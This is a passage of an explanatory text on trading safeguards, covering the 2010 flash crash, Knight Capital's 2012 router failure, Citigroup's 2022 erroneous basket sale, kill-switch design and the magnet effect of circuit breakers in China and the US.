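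### Single stocks and the firms' own pauses

At 2:45:28 CME's Stop Logic safeguard paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. The price steadied when trading resumed and soon began to recover. But a second liquidity crisis was under way in individual stocks and exchange-traded funds, where some of the day's worst prices came after the E-mini's recovery had begun.

Many of the trading firms the staffs interviewed had built pauses into their own systems, which stopped trading when prices moved past a preset threshold so that people could check what was going on. They had good reasons to pause, since a very large price move might mean that the data were wrong, that the firm was close to its loss limit, or that news had broken that the program could not read. After the pause, some firms came back with worse prices or smaller orders, and a significant number left the market completely. Others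 switched to manual trading and could follow only a few stocks because volume had risen almost tenfold.

For a single firm, the pause works much like a hard limit. A firm that stops trading does not add to its position, and if other firms are still bidding, the price hardly changes. But each pause leaves fewer bidders. If ten firms are bidding for a stock and a sale of 1,000 shares lowers its price by 1 percent, the same sale might lower it by 2 percent after five of the firms have paused, and by 10 percent after nine have. Each pause therefore makes the next price move larger, which pushes the price to the thresholds of firms that would have waited longer. Each firm calculates its threshold from its own position and the price, without accounting for how many other firms are about to stop for the same reason.

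Brokers that normally filled small investors' orders themselves also sent those orders to the exchanges instead, adding to the selling there. Many of those orders were stop orders triggered by the falling prices. They arrived as market orders, which could be filled at any bid, and for some stocks the only bids left were stub quotes. Market makers posted these absurd prices, such as a bid of one cent or an offer of $100,000, to meet a formal duty to quote on both sides, and did not expect anybody to trade at them.

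Shares of Accenture, a consulting company, traded at $39.98 at 2:46, one cent at 2:49 and $39.51 by 2:50, according to another paper called *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016). Someone paid almost $100,000 for a share of Apple. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 prices. The exchanges and FINRA later cancelled these trades.

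The cancellations protected people who had sold at a penny, but they also gave firms a reason not to buy in a crash. A firm might buy a $40 stock at $10 and resell it at $25. The exchanges would cancel the purchase because it was 75 percent away from the earlier price, but they would let the sale stand because it was less than 60 percent away. The firm would then owe shares it no longer had and would have to buy them back for about $40. The staffs noted that uncertainty about cancellations can make firms less willing to provide liquidity.

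The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger during the crash. Its first threshold was then a 10 percent fall in the Dow, which was down about 9 percent at its lowest point. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading.

### Did high-frequency traders cause the crash?

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade from May 3 to May 6, including which accounts bought and sold. They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behaviour. They classified an account as an intermediary if, on the three days before the crash, it traded regularly but kept its net position small compared with its volume. They called the 16 most active intermediaries High Frequency Traders and the rest Market Makers.

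The High Frequency Traders never held a net position of more than about 4,000 contracts, and the Market Makers never more than 1,500. In the minutes before the crash, longer-term investors wanted to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other longer-term investors wanted to buy. These intermediaries could not have absorbed the difference without exceeding their usual limits. A group that the paper calls Opportunistic Traders, which included arbitrageurs, bought most of it.

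The researchers then compared, second by second, how the intermediaries' holdings moved with prices. For High Frequency Traders, the relationship on May 6 was the same as on the three days before, but for Market Makers it changed. The 2011 version of the paper concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but that their responses to the selling made it worse. They could do so even though the relationship had not changed, because a program that sells when it holds too much does no harm if there are buyers but can push the price down sharply when there are hardly any. Shortly before the pause, High Frequency Traders aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts that they had accumulated, taking whatever bids were left.

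This is good evidence about who traded, but the data leave out orders that never traded, so they cannot show who withdrew bids or when. The joint report also drew on an early version of this analysis, so its agreement with Kirilenko and colleagues is not independent confirmation.

CME objected to the emphasis on the large seller. In an October 2010 statement, it pointed out that the seller's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume, that the orders were legitimate hedges sent in small pieces, and that more than half of them traded while prices were rising. But a seller with a small share of the volume can still account for much of the net selling if most of the volume is the same contracts changing hands repeatedly. The 35,000 contracts that the company sold during the fall are about as many as the whole 30,000-contract gap. CME's last point is stronger, because a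 program that sold more contracts as prices rose than as they fell cannot explain the crash on its own.

### Broken arbitrage

Menkveld and Yueshen (2019), in *The Flash Crash: A Cautionary Tale About Highly Fragmented Markets*, suggest that the link between markets had also failed by 2:45. Normally, an arbitrageur who buys from a large seller in one market quickly resells in another, so the seller is in effect dealing with buyers across markets (Menkveld 2017). If arbitrage stops, the seller can trade only with local buyers.

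The two economists used records of Waddell & Reed's own trades and snapshots of the order book taken every 25 milliseconds to measure how far the prices of nearly equivalent assets had drifted apart. They estimate that arbitrage between the E-mini and SPY broke down at about 2:44:27, a minute before the pause, and did not recover until about 2:53:33. INSEAD Knowledge adds that the stocks whose prices first diverged across trading venues were also the first to crash. Madhavan's 2012 study of exchange-traded funds, which the CFA Institute summarizes, likewise found that the division of trading among many venues helps explain the most extreme price moves.

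The E-mini had been falling steeply for about two minutes by 2:44:27, so broken arbitrage can't have started the crash. But it could well explain why the last minute of the decline was so severe.

Aldrich and colleagues examined the same link using every message in the order books for the E-mini and for SPY on Nasdaq. On a normal day, when the E-mini's price changes in Chicago, orders for SPY in New Jersey shift a few milliseconds later. On May 6 this continued until the five-second pause, even after arbitrage had broken down by Menkveld and Yueshen's measure. After the pause, the response disappeared for at least eight minutes. For about three of those minutes, SPY consistently traded above the equivalent future, and the gap reached five index points or more.

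Nobody closed that gap, although it offered an easy profit. Aldrich and colleagues suspect that position limits were the reason. Arbitrageurs had spent the crash buying E-minis and selling SPY. Normally the flow soon reverses and lets them unwind these positions, but this time it kept running in one direction, and many may have reached the limits agreed with their clearing firms, the companies that guarantee their trades. If this is right, limits that protected each firm helped to disconnect the two markets. Aldrich and colleagues had no data on the firms' positions, so they offer this explanation as a conjecture.

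### Was there a warning?

A market maker loses money by trading with people who know more than it does. Easley, Lopez de Prado and O'Hara (2011), in *The Microstructure of the ‘Flash Crash’*, call order flow toxic when this happens on a large scale, and argue that toxicity drives market makers away. Their measure, VPIN, estimates how one-sided trading is by dividing it into buckets of equal volume, labeling the volume as buying or selling, and averaging the imbalance over recent buckets. They reported that VPIN for the E-mini had reached its highest level ever by 2:30 p.m., just before the crash.

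Andersen and Bondarenko (2011), in *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, recalculated VPIN from all E-mini trades between January 2008 and July 2010. They found that it was about 0.53 just before the crash, a level it had exceeded on 26 earlier days, or about once a month, and that it reached its record high only after the crash.

They also argued that VPIN mostly measures how busy the market is. The original method labels everything traded within one minute as buying if the price rose and as selling if it fell. On an ordinary day, a bucket of 40,000 contracts takes about eight minutes to fill. If five of those minutes count as buying and three as selling, with equal volume in each, the imbalance is 25 percent. In a frantic market, a single minute can fill the whole bucket, and the imbalance is then 100 percent, whatever the actual mix of buying and selling. When Andersen and Bondarenko labelled blocks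 of equal volume instead of whole minutes, VPIN's link with trading volume almost disappeared, and high VPIN was associated with lower volatility.

Easley and colleagues (2012), in *Flow Toxicity and Liquidity in a High Frequency World*, had meanwhile introduced a different way to label trades and found VPIN a useful indicator of short-term volatility. Andersen and Bondarenko tested that version too and found that it had exceeded its pre-crash level on 49 earlier days. In a reply also called *VPIN and the Flash Crash*, Easley and colleagues (2014) rejected the criticism, saying it attacked a method they did not advocate and conclusions they had not drawn.

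For anyone designing a safeguard, the number of false alarms matters more than the argument about method, which may continue. A halt set to trigger at VPIN's level at 2:30 p.m. on May 6 would also have stopped the market on dozens of days when little happened.

### A simulated crash

Aldrich and colleagues also built a simulation to check whether the staffs' explanation could work. It has one asset and three traders. Two are high-frequency traders that follow a simple rule. If the price has dropped by at least two ticks (the smallest price steps) over two periods, they sell to every bidder at the best price and post new quotes one tick lower. They do the reverse when the price rises. The third trader represents everyone else and places orders at random. The researchers define a crash as a price move of more than 5 percent, up or down, within about a minute.

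The outcome depends on how often the third trader acts. When it takes 80 percent of the turns, none of 100 simulated runs ends in a crash. At 50 percent, 53 runs do, and at 10 percent, 80 do. Tilting the third trader's orders toward selling, to imitate Waddell & Reed's program, raises the number of crashes at 50 percent participation from 53 to 68.

So a crash can happen without news or a faulty program if high-frequency traders follow the price and there are too few other participants. However, the high-frequency rule was written to behave this way, and the paper states that it does not accurately describe real firms. The simulation shows that the mechanism is possible, but Kirilenko and colleagues' account data are better evidence that something like it happened.

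### The Sarao case

In 2015 the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London, with spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program typically placed offers to sell 600 E-minis at each of four prices a little above the market, 2,400 contracts in all, and moved them as the price changed so that nobody would take them. The government alleged that these orders created a false impression of heavy selling and contributed to the crash.

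Aldrich and colleagues confirmed that offers to sell far outnumbered bids at those distant prices in the half hour before the crash. They then used data from 34 trading days in 2010 and 2011 to measure how such an imbalance affects the price over the next five seconds. An extra 2,400 contracts at Sarao's usual distance lowered the price by at most 0.0135 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). The E-mini fell about 500 basis points in the crash, roughly 37,000 times as much. The measured effect was statistically significant only when the sample included May 6.

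That makes Sarao an unlikely main cause, but an average over mostly calm days is weak evidence about a market in which bids are already disappearing. The paper concedes that some programs may have treated the sell offers far from the market price as a warning and left the market, and that nobody can now disprove this. It adds that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it.

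Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in November 2016, and in January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to a year of home confinement. His plea did not settle how much his orders contributed to the crash.

### What the five-second pause achieved

Stop Logic was the only exchange safeguard that clearly intervened at the worst point of the crash. Its permitted range for the E-mini was six index points, or about 0.6 percent. At 2:45:28, waiting stop orders would have pushed the price beyond that range, so Stop Logic paused trading. Five seconds later, an auction set a new price and normal trading resumed.

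The staffs credited the pause with halting the fall. The best evidence for their view is that the price rose even though the large seller's program kept selling until about 2:51 under the same 9 percent rule. Buyers must therefore have come back, which was the intended effect of the halts the Brady Report proposed in 1988. The pause took only seconds, while the Task Force had imagined a much longer break, because most of the traders that had to reassess the market were programs.

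Aldrich and colleagues are less sure that the pause deserves the credit. They found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after the E-mini reopened. They also found that from 2:42:45 somebody was reporting off-exchange trades in SPY late, so old, higher prices appeared in the public data feed mixed with current ones. The delay grew to 90 seconds at 2:46:18, at which point the rules required such trades to be labeled as late. Market makers' programs may have withdrawn because they could not distinguish current prices from old ones, and returned when the confusing reports stopped for a while. The pause could have helped indirectly by giving firms time to catch up on their reporting. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation tentative, and the late reports may have been only a symptom of frantic trading.

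Whichever explanation is right, the pause did not help every market. It stopped trading in one futures contract, while shares and funds that depended on the same traders kept trading. Accenture's share price fell to one cent more than three minutes after the pause.

A single crash is also hard to generalize from. Aldrich and colleagues compared May 6 with August 9, 2011, when the CME handled a record number of messages in a similarly nervous market. Between 2:15 and 3:15 p.m., the E-mini followed much the same path on both days, except that it didn't crash in 2011. Heavy message traffic and nervous traders were therefore not enough to cause a crash. But researchers don't have the code of the programs that were trading, and they can't rerun the afternoon without the large sale, without Sarao or without the pause. No news justified the fall, so the people who bought at 2:45:33 got a bargain.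 After a real shock, the same five-second pause could give more sellers time to arrive, and May 6 provides no evidence about how a pause would work then.

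## Why did Knight Capital's own controls fail to stop its router in 2012?

For about 45 minutes after the market opened on August 1, 2012, a program at Knight Capital kept sending orders to buy and sell shares for customers whose orders it had already filled. Nobody at the firm intended this, and the program would have done the same in any market. In the flash crash, by contrast, most programs did what their designers intended, and the trouble came from how they reacted to one another.

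Knight was one of the largest market makers in US shares. It was known for executing trades for retail brokers such as TD Ameritrade and E*Trade, according to The New York Times' *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (2012). The fullest account of the failure is the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight accepted it without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

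### A counter that no longer counted

Knight's order router, SMARS, received customers' orders (parent orders) from other parts of Knight's system, split them into smaller child orders and sent these to trading venues. It once had a function called Power Peg, with a counter that added up the shares traded and stopped the child orders when the parent order was filled.

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter of filled shares to an earlier point in the router's code. This broke Power Peg's check for whether an order had been filled, but nobody noticed because Knight did not retest Power Peg.

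Suppose a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router buys them 100 at a time. The router continues while 1,000 − n is above zero, where n is its count of shares bought. It should stop after ten purchases, but if n stays at zero, it never stops. The quantity 1,000 − n works like a barrier function. On August 1, the router's value for this quantity stayed where it started, while the true value, based on the shares actually bought, fell far below zero.

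The fault did no harm for seven years. Then Knight prepared for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, due to start on August 1, 2012. Its programmers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag, a yes-or-no marker, that had switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if every server had the new code. Knight installed it in stages from July 27, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

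On August 1, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth server the flag started Power Peg. The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, totaling more than 397 million shares. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, or about $10 million per minute of the malfunction.

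### Ninety-seven emails and a bad repair

Knight had a chance to find the fault before the market opened. At about 8:01 a.m., the router began processing other orders for the new program, and an internal system began emailing a group of employees messages that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It had sent 97 of them by 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the event. That may be a little optimistic, since someone who did not know that Power Peg was still on a server could have found the word "disabled" reassuring.

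After the opening, the technology team looked for the cause while the router kept trading. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident and no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. One attempted repair was to undo the latest change, a natural response to a new fault, by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it. This restored the previous version, which was the dangerous one. Incoming orders still carried the flag that activated Power Peg, so it started on those servers too.

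### Why no control stopped the orders

Knight had checks in several systems that handled orders before they reached its router, SMARS. These checks could not catch the error because the customers' orders were ordinary and the error arose inside SMARS. Knight had the information it needed to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, but did not do so. Another part of its system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but did not send this information to SMARS.

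One control stopped the router from sending child orders to buy at more than 9.5 percent above the best offer, or to sell at more than 9.5 percent below the best bid, as measured when the parent order arrived. But it did not cover parent orders that arrived before the opening and were meant for the opening auction, which included all 212 parent orders. Even if it had covered them, it would not have limited how much the router traded within that price range.

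The unwanted shares piled up in an internal account called the 33 Account, which had a position limit of $2 million. The final positions came to $6.65 billion, so at a steady pace they would have passed $2 million in about one second. Knight had not connected the limit to any automatic control, so exceeding it did not stop the orders. Knight also had no firm-wide capital threshold that would block further orders. Where its trading groups had position limits, those limits did not count unfilled orders.

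Knight relied mainly on a monitoring tool called PMON, which displayed positions after the trades had occurred. Senior employees saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened. But PMON sent no automatic alerts and did not display the limits, so its users had to remember them. It also lagged when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. The 33 Account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Knight was capable of automatic shutdowns, since it already had one for certain strategies of one trading group, triggered by their profit and loss.

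The exchanges' safeguards did not stop Knight either. The NYSE told reporters that its circuit breakers had worked normally, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms’ shares* (2012). Those safeguards react to prices, and the Industry Working Group (2012), a committee of exchanges, brokers and investment firms, told the SEC that prices had not moved enough for them to halt the activity in time. But the SEC later reported that in 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half of the trading.

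Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, took a more favourable view, crediting the rules adopted after the flash crash with limiting the damage because they halted some stocks and settled in advance which trades the exchanges could cancel (quoted in the law firm CMS's *SEC*, 2012). Most of Knight's trades stood, which Schapiro later defended by arguing that Knight should bear the cost of its own mistakes (Financial Planning, *Schapiro*). The reforms were not designed to protect a firm from its own router, though they may well have protected other investors.

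### What Knight had certified

Rule 15c3-5, the SEC's rule on pre-trade controls, already applied to Knight. In March 2012, a few months before the failure, Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification the rule requires, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" in place to comply.

The SEC found that certifying that processes exist does not amount to certifying that controls are reasonably designed and comply with the rule. It accepted that the certification's wording was a drafting mistake and that the chief executive believed he was certifying the controls themselves. Eight senior employees had earlier signed similar statements with the same belief.

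Better wording would have made the certificate false, because the controls did not comply, and it would not have stopped the router. The more serious problem was the weak evidence behind the signature. Knight's first review largely listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended, so it could not have found a missing one. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned or whether PMON could block an order. Employees even disagreed about whether some later reviews had to evaluate the controls or just confirm that they existed.

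Knight had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to produce live quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether other systems could send erroneous orders for other reasons. When the SEC (2013) announced its first penalty under the rule, $12 million against Knight, SEC official Daniel Hawke argued that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

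### Missing dynamics inside the firm

Knight did not account for which code each of its own servers held or what the flag would do there. It could have discovered both by comparing the files on the eight machines. In the flash crash, by contrast, firms had failed to account for other firms' programs.

Other traders' responses still affected the size of Knight's loss. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) found that stocks in which Knight built up large positions moved about 4 percent in the direction of its trades and became much harder to trade. Prices took a day to recover, and large investors paid higher trading costs for more than a week. Knight's loss was about 7 percent of its final positions. If other traders had taken the opposite side at unchanged prices, the loss would have been far smaller, but the router would still have kept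 sending orders.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Citigroup's London broker had many of the automatic blocks that Knight lacked, but it still sold $1.4 billion of European shares by mistake on May 2, 2022. Two UK regulators investigated: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises market conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the financial soundness of large firms.

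The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) describes a trader who meant to sell a $58 million basket of shares but typed 58 million into the field for index units instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth thousands of dollars, so the basket came to $444 billion. The trader then checked a field that multiplies the quantity by the index price. Because a data feed was down, the system had substituted a price of −1, so the field showed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected size.

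A pop-up window listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some reported hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, but most reported soft blocks, and the trader dismissed all of those with one click. A final window correctly showed the remaining value, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders went to an algorithm that sells in small pieces over the day.

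| What happened to the basket | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks cancelled part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| The trading system did not accept some orders | 7 | $7 billion |
| The trading system suspended orders after they began to trade | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest could still trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

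Citigroup's controls stopped more than 90 percent of the basket by value, but what got through was still far larger than the intended sale. The main hard block capped each order at $2 billion but did not cap the basket. The average order was worth about $1.3 billion, and 349 orders just under the cap could have totaled almost $700 billion. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on whole baskets since 2013, and by the time of the error its limit was $4 billion. The firm had never introduced that block in London, where the FCA concluded it would have cancelled the entire basket.

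Another hard block compared each order with the stock's average daily trading volume. It would also have stopped the entire basket, but it applied only to orders that bypassed the algorithms. A third control suspended trading in a stock after its price had moved by a set percentage, but it suspended only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that percentage from 5 to 15 in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

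Human monitoring also failed. The team that normally monitored these orders was on leave, and its replacements did not escalate 284 alerts about large orders. Instead, they phoned other trading desks and searched the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 suspension alerts, and that team sent an email 20 minutes after the problem was over. The trader noticed at 9:07 that the desk's position looked wrong, and cancelled the orders at 9:10:30 after several attempts. At the average pace of about $100 million a minute, the desk would have sold roughly $350 million more in those three and a half minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the regulators fined it about £61.6 million in total.

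An earlier incident at the same firm was closer to Knight's. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) recounts that in January 2021 Citigroup switched off some checks in its router because another system already performed them. A software bug also switched off the router's check for duplicate orders. In May 2021 the router began sending about 600 orders a second in one stock. The exchange noticed the problem, but Citigroup did not, because its monitoring relied on notifications from the disabled duplicate check. By the time staff had obtained approval and cancelled the parent order, the router had generated 1,066,493 child orders. The regulator also criticized Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time and never following an order through all of them to find gaps between systems.

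### What a kill switch needs

After Knight's failure, nearly everyone at a public discussion held by the SEC supported kill switches, according to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market “Kill Switch” Dominates SEC Roundtable* (2012). Some speakers worried about triggering them too easily. Anna Ewing, Nasdaq's chief information officer, warned against treating a kill switch as a "big red easy button", according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren’t a “big red easy button”* (2012).

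At Knight and Citigroup, the hard part was deciding when to press it. People saw positions growing or prices falling and spent precious minutes looking for an explanation. A trigger tied to a measured quantity removes the need for one. The Industry Working Group proposed that each exchange track a broker's exposure through the day, calculated as

E = Σ |qᵢ| · pᵢ

where qᵢ is the number of shares of stock i that the broker has bought minus the number it has sold, and pᵢ is the price. The absolute value is essential. Knight's purchases and sales nearly cancelled out, so a limit on the simple total would have registered about $350 million, while E was $6.65 billion. The exchange would warn the broker at set percentages of its limit, shut off its trading at the limit, and restart only after an authorized person at the broker had confirmed by voice.

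The measurement must not depend on the software that may have failed. Knight's router no longer kept a correct count, and Citigroup's disabled check raised no alarm. The Industry Working Group recommended drop copies, which are records of a firm's trades that the venue sends separately from the normal order channel. A firm can compare these with its own records to find discrepancies quickly.

Speed determines where the trigger has to be. If a firm can tolerate an exposure of at most M, its exposure grows by r dollars a second, and the switch needs τ seconds to take full effect, then

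trigger ≤ M − r · τ

Knight's exposure grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. If it could tolerate $100 million, a switch that takes 10 seconds to work would have to trigger at $75 million or below. If people need five minutes to agree and act, exposure grows by about $740 million in that time, so no trigger is low enough. A firm cannot know in advance how fast its exposure will grow, because that depends on the fault in the program, but it can cap the value of the orders it sends each second. Limits on the rate of orders caused most of the suspensions at Citigroup in 2022, although nobody had designed them to catch a mistyped basket.

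The switch must also cover every route an order can take to the market. Citigroup's limit on daily volume covered only one of two routes, and its limit on baskets covered only one city. UK rules required the firm to be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, but its trader still needed several attempts. The Industry Working Group's switch has a similar gap, because each exchange sees only the trades on its own market. The group suggested that exchanges notify one another of a shutdown, and that the clearing company, which handles trades from all US stock markets, might eventually run a combined control. In 2012, however, some firms still held back their trade records until late in the day, hours after a switch would have had to act.

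## Do circuit breakers change the behaviour they are meant to limit?

Most traders react when a safeguard is about to trigger, unlike the faulty program at Knight, which would have sent the same orders regardless. If enough traders sell to get ahead of a halt, they push the price toward the level that triggers it, which is called the magnet effect.

### How the fear of a halt can cause one

Suppose an index closed yesterday at 100 and now stands at 95, and trading halts if it falls to 93. A hundred funds each want to sell 10 blocks of shares. Buyers take 100 blocks a minute at the current price, and every additional 100 blocks sold in that minute lower the index by 0.3 points.

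If the funds spread their sales over ten minutes, they sell 100 blocks a minute and the index stays at 95. If they fear a halt and try to sell everything in two minutes, they sell 500 blocks a minute. The index then falls 1.2 points in the first minute and falls below 93 before the end of the second. The funds want to sell the same amount in both cases, and no news arrives in either.

None of the funds has to be irrational for this to happen. Let c be the extra cost of selling in a hurry, L the cost of being locked in by a halt, and q the probability of a halt. A fund does better by hurrying when

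q · L > c

If c is 1 percent of the fund's position and L is 5 percent, hurrying is better than waiting once q is above 20 percent. If few funds hurry, q is low and waiting is better. If most hurry, a halt is almost certain, so the rest should hurry too. The same market can settle into either pattern, and a rumour might be enough to switch it from one to the other.

*Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994) gave an early formal account of how circuit breakers can enlarge the price swings they are meant to limit. In its model, the possibility of a halt leads people who have to trade to do so earlier, when fewer others are ready to take the other side.

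### A model with optimists and pessimists

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found that a magnet effect can arise even if nobody has private information or tries to outwit anyone else. In the model, as set out in a draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017), two groups of risk-averse investors trade a stock and a riskless bond over one day. They disagree about how fast the stock's dividend will grow. One group has correct beliefs, while the other becomes too pessimistic after bad news and too optimistic after good news. Neither learns from the other. If the stock's price falls by a set fraction of its starting price, the stock market closes for the rest of the day.

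Without a circuit breaker, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. The more optimistic group borrows to buy extra shares, which is reasonably safe as long as it can sell some whenever the price drops. Once the market closes, the group can't sell, and a loan could bankrupt it if more bad news arrives. So it has to repay its debt by the time of the closure, and the pessimists are the only buyers for its shares. At the threshold, the price therefore equals the pessimists' valuation, however little of the wealth they own.

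Suppose the optimists value the stock at 100 and the pessimists at 90. If the pessimists own 20 percent of the wealth, the price without a circuit breaker is 98, and a closure lowers it to 90. If they own half, the price is 95, and a closure lowers it by 5 points. The circuit breaker lowers the price most when pessimists own a small share of the wealth, which surprised the economists.

The optimists anticipate this, so they start reducing their debt well before the price reaches the threshold, which lowers the price throughout the day. As the price nears the threshold, volatility rises sharply, trading increases, and big losses become more likely relative to big gains. To measure the magnet effect, Chen and colleagues compare the probability of reaching the threshold within a given time with and without the circuit breaker. The two probabilities are almost equal when the price is far from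 the threshold. The gap between them usually widens as the price approaches, then closes when the price is so near that it is almost certain to reach the threshold in both cases.

In the model, circuit breakers do make very large daily price ranges less likely, because a closed market cannot fall further, but they make moderate ones more likely. A circuit breaker on rising prices makes its threshold harder to reach, which is the opposite of a magnet effect. The basic model assumes that the market closes for the rest of the day, whereas the first US halt lasts 15 minutes. It also leaves out the failures of information and coordination that halts are supposed to fix, so it is better for showing the harms of halts than for weighing them against the benefits. According to a later abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), the rule can make investors better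 or worse off overall, depending on whether they trade mainly to share risk or to speculate irrationally.

The economists tested the predictions on trades in E-mini S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, measuring how far the market was from the nearest threshold at each moment. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that volatility, trading volume and the tilt toward losses all increased as that distance shrank, and that volatility rose faster the closer the market got to the threshold. This fits the model, but the market only gets near a threshold on days of steep falls, when volatility is likely to be high anyway.

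### What a pause is supposed to achieve

The Brady Report recommended halts so that firms could settle up and exchanges could publish order imbalances. Greenwald and Stein (1991) modeled part of this argument. *How Effective are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2017) summarizes the model as a trade-off in which traders lose the ability to trade immediately but exchange information more fully. In a fast market, buyers don't know at what price their orders will execute, so some stay away even if they think the shares are cheap. An auction after a pause gives them a reason to come back.

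A pause also helps people who trade with borrowed money. When their shares fall, they must deposit more cash, called margin, or their broker may sell the shares. *Critical Market Crashes* gives the standard argument that a halt lets brokers reach their clients for instructions or extra margin. If the cash arrives during the halt, the broker doesn't have to sell the shares into a falling market.

The usual reply is that a halt only postpones volatility, and Fama argued in 1989 that it spills over into the period after trading resumes. Kyle's 1988 article is harder to classify because Hautsch and Horvath cite it for the view that halts calm markets, while Kasahara and Yamada (2026), in *Effectiveness of Trading Pauses*, list it among the critics of halts.

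The effect of a pause depends largely on why the price is falling. Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues (2020), in *Market impacts of circuit breakers*, distinguish price moves caused by new information from temporary moves caused by people selling because they are nervous or need cash. A pause can help with temporary moves because it gives better-informed buyers time to arrive. If the shares are now worth less, a pause only delays the fall, as a price band does, and probably makes trading rougher afterwards.

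Halts can also counter panics that resemble bank runs, in which everyone sells because everyone else is selling. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) describes circuit breakers as the standard regulatory tool against such runs, though a poorly understood one. However, traders also rush to sell when they expect a halt.

### China in January 2016

After a severe fall in share prices in 2015, China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker based on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies. A fall of 5 percent from the previous close stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7 percent closed the market for the day.

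On January 4, 2016, the first trading day under the rule, the index fell 5 percent and trading stopped. Seven minutes after trading resumed, the index was down 7 percent and the market closed. On January 7 the index hit both thresholds again, and the session lasted 30 minutes. The authorities suspended the rule indefinitely that day.

Guillaumie and colleagues suggest that investors rushed to sell because they knew the thresholds and feared being unable to sell once trading stopped. The close spacing of the thresholds would have made this worse. The first halt gave anyone who still wanted to sell 15 minutes to consider that a further fall of only two percentage points would close the exchanges until the next day.

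The United States had seen something similar on October 27, 1997, the first time its market-wide circuit breaker triggered. At 2:36 p.m., with the Dow down 350 points, or 4.54 percent, trading stopped for half an hour. By 3:30 the Dow had lost another 200 points, which closed the market for the day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) describes a consensus afterward that the thresholds were too low and too close together, and that this, along with the threat of a full closure, may have added to the selling after the first halt. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, so the rule had halted trading for a decline that was bad but not catastrophic.

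*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) found that the Chinese halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. I would be careful about blaming the whole decline on the rule, because the market was already under stress and nobody can observe how far prices would have fallen on those two days without a threshold. On January 4, the market closed seven minutes after it reopened. That is hard to explain unless traders were rushing to sell, but it is evidence from a single day.

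### Four halts in March 2020

The current US rule first triggered in March 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic spread. According to the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group, the S&P 500 fell at least 7 percent from the previous day's close on four days that month but never reached the second threshold of 13 percent.

| Date | Time of the halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
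| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

Before these events, some experts had wanted to raise the first threshold to 10 percent. In 2016 a subcommittee advising the SEC cited signs that selling in China had intensified near the limit. The Working Group, made up of exchanges, FINRA and advisers from large trading and investment firms, rejected the increase. It concluded that the evidence did not support a magnet effect at 7 or 13 percent, and drew no conclusion about 20 percent because the market had never come close to it.

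It mainly argued that prices did not behave as if the thresholds attracted them. On March 11 the index fell 6.07 percent and then started to rise. On the other days it kept falling after the halt and stopped at levels with no obvious connection to 7 or 13 percent.

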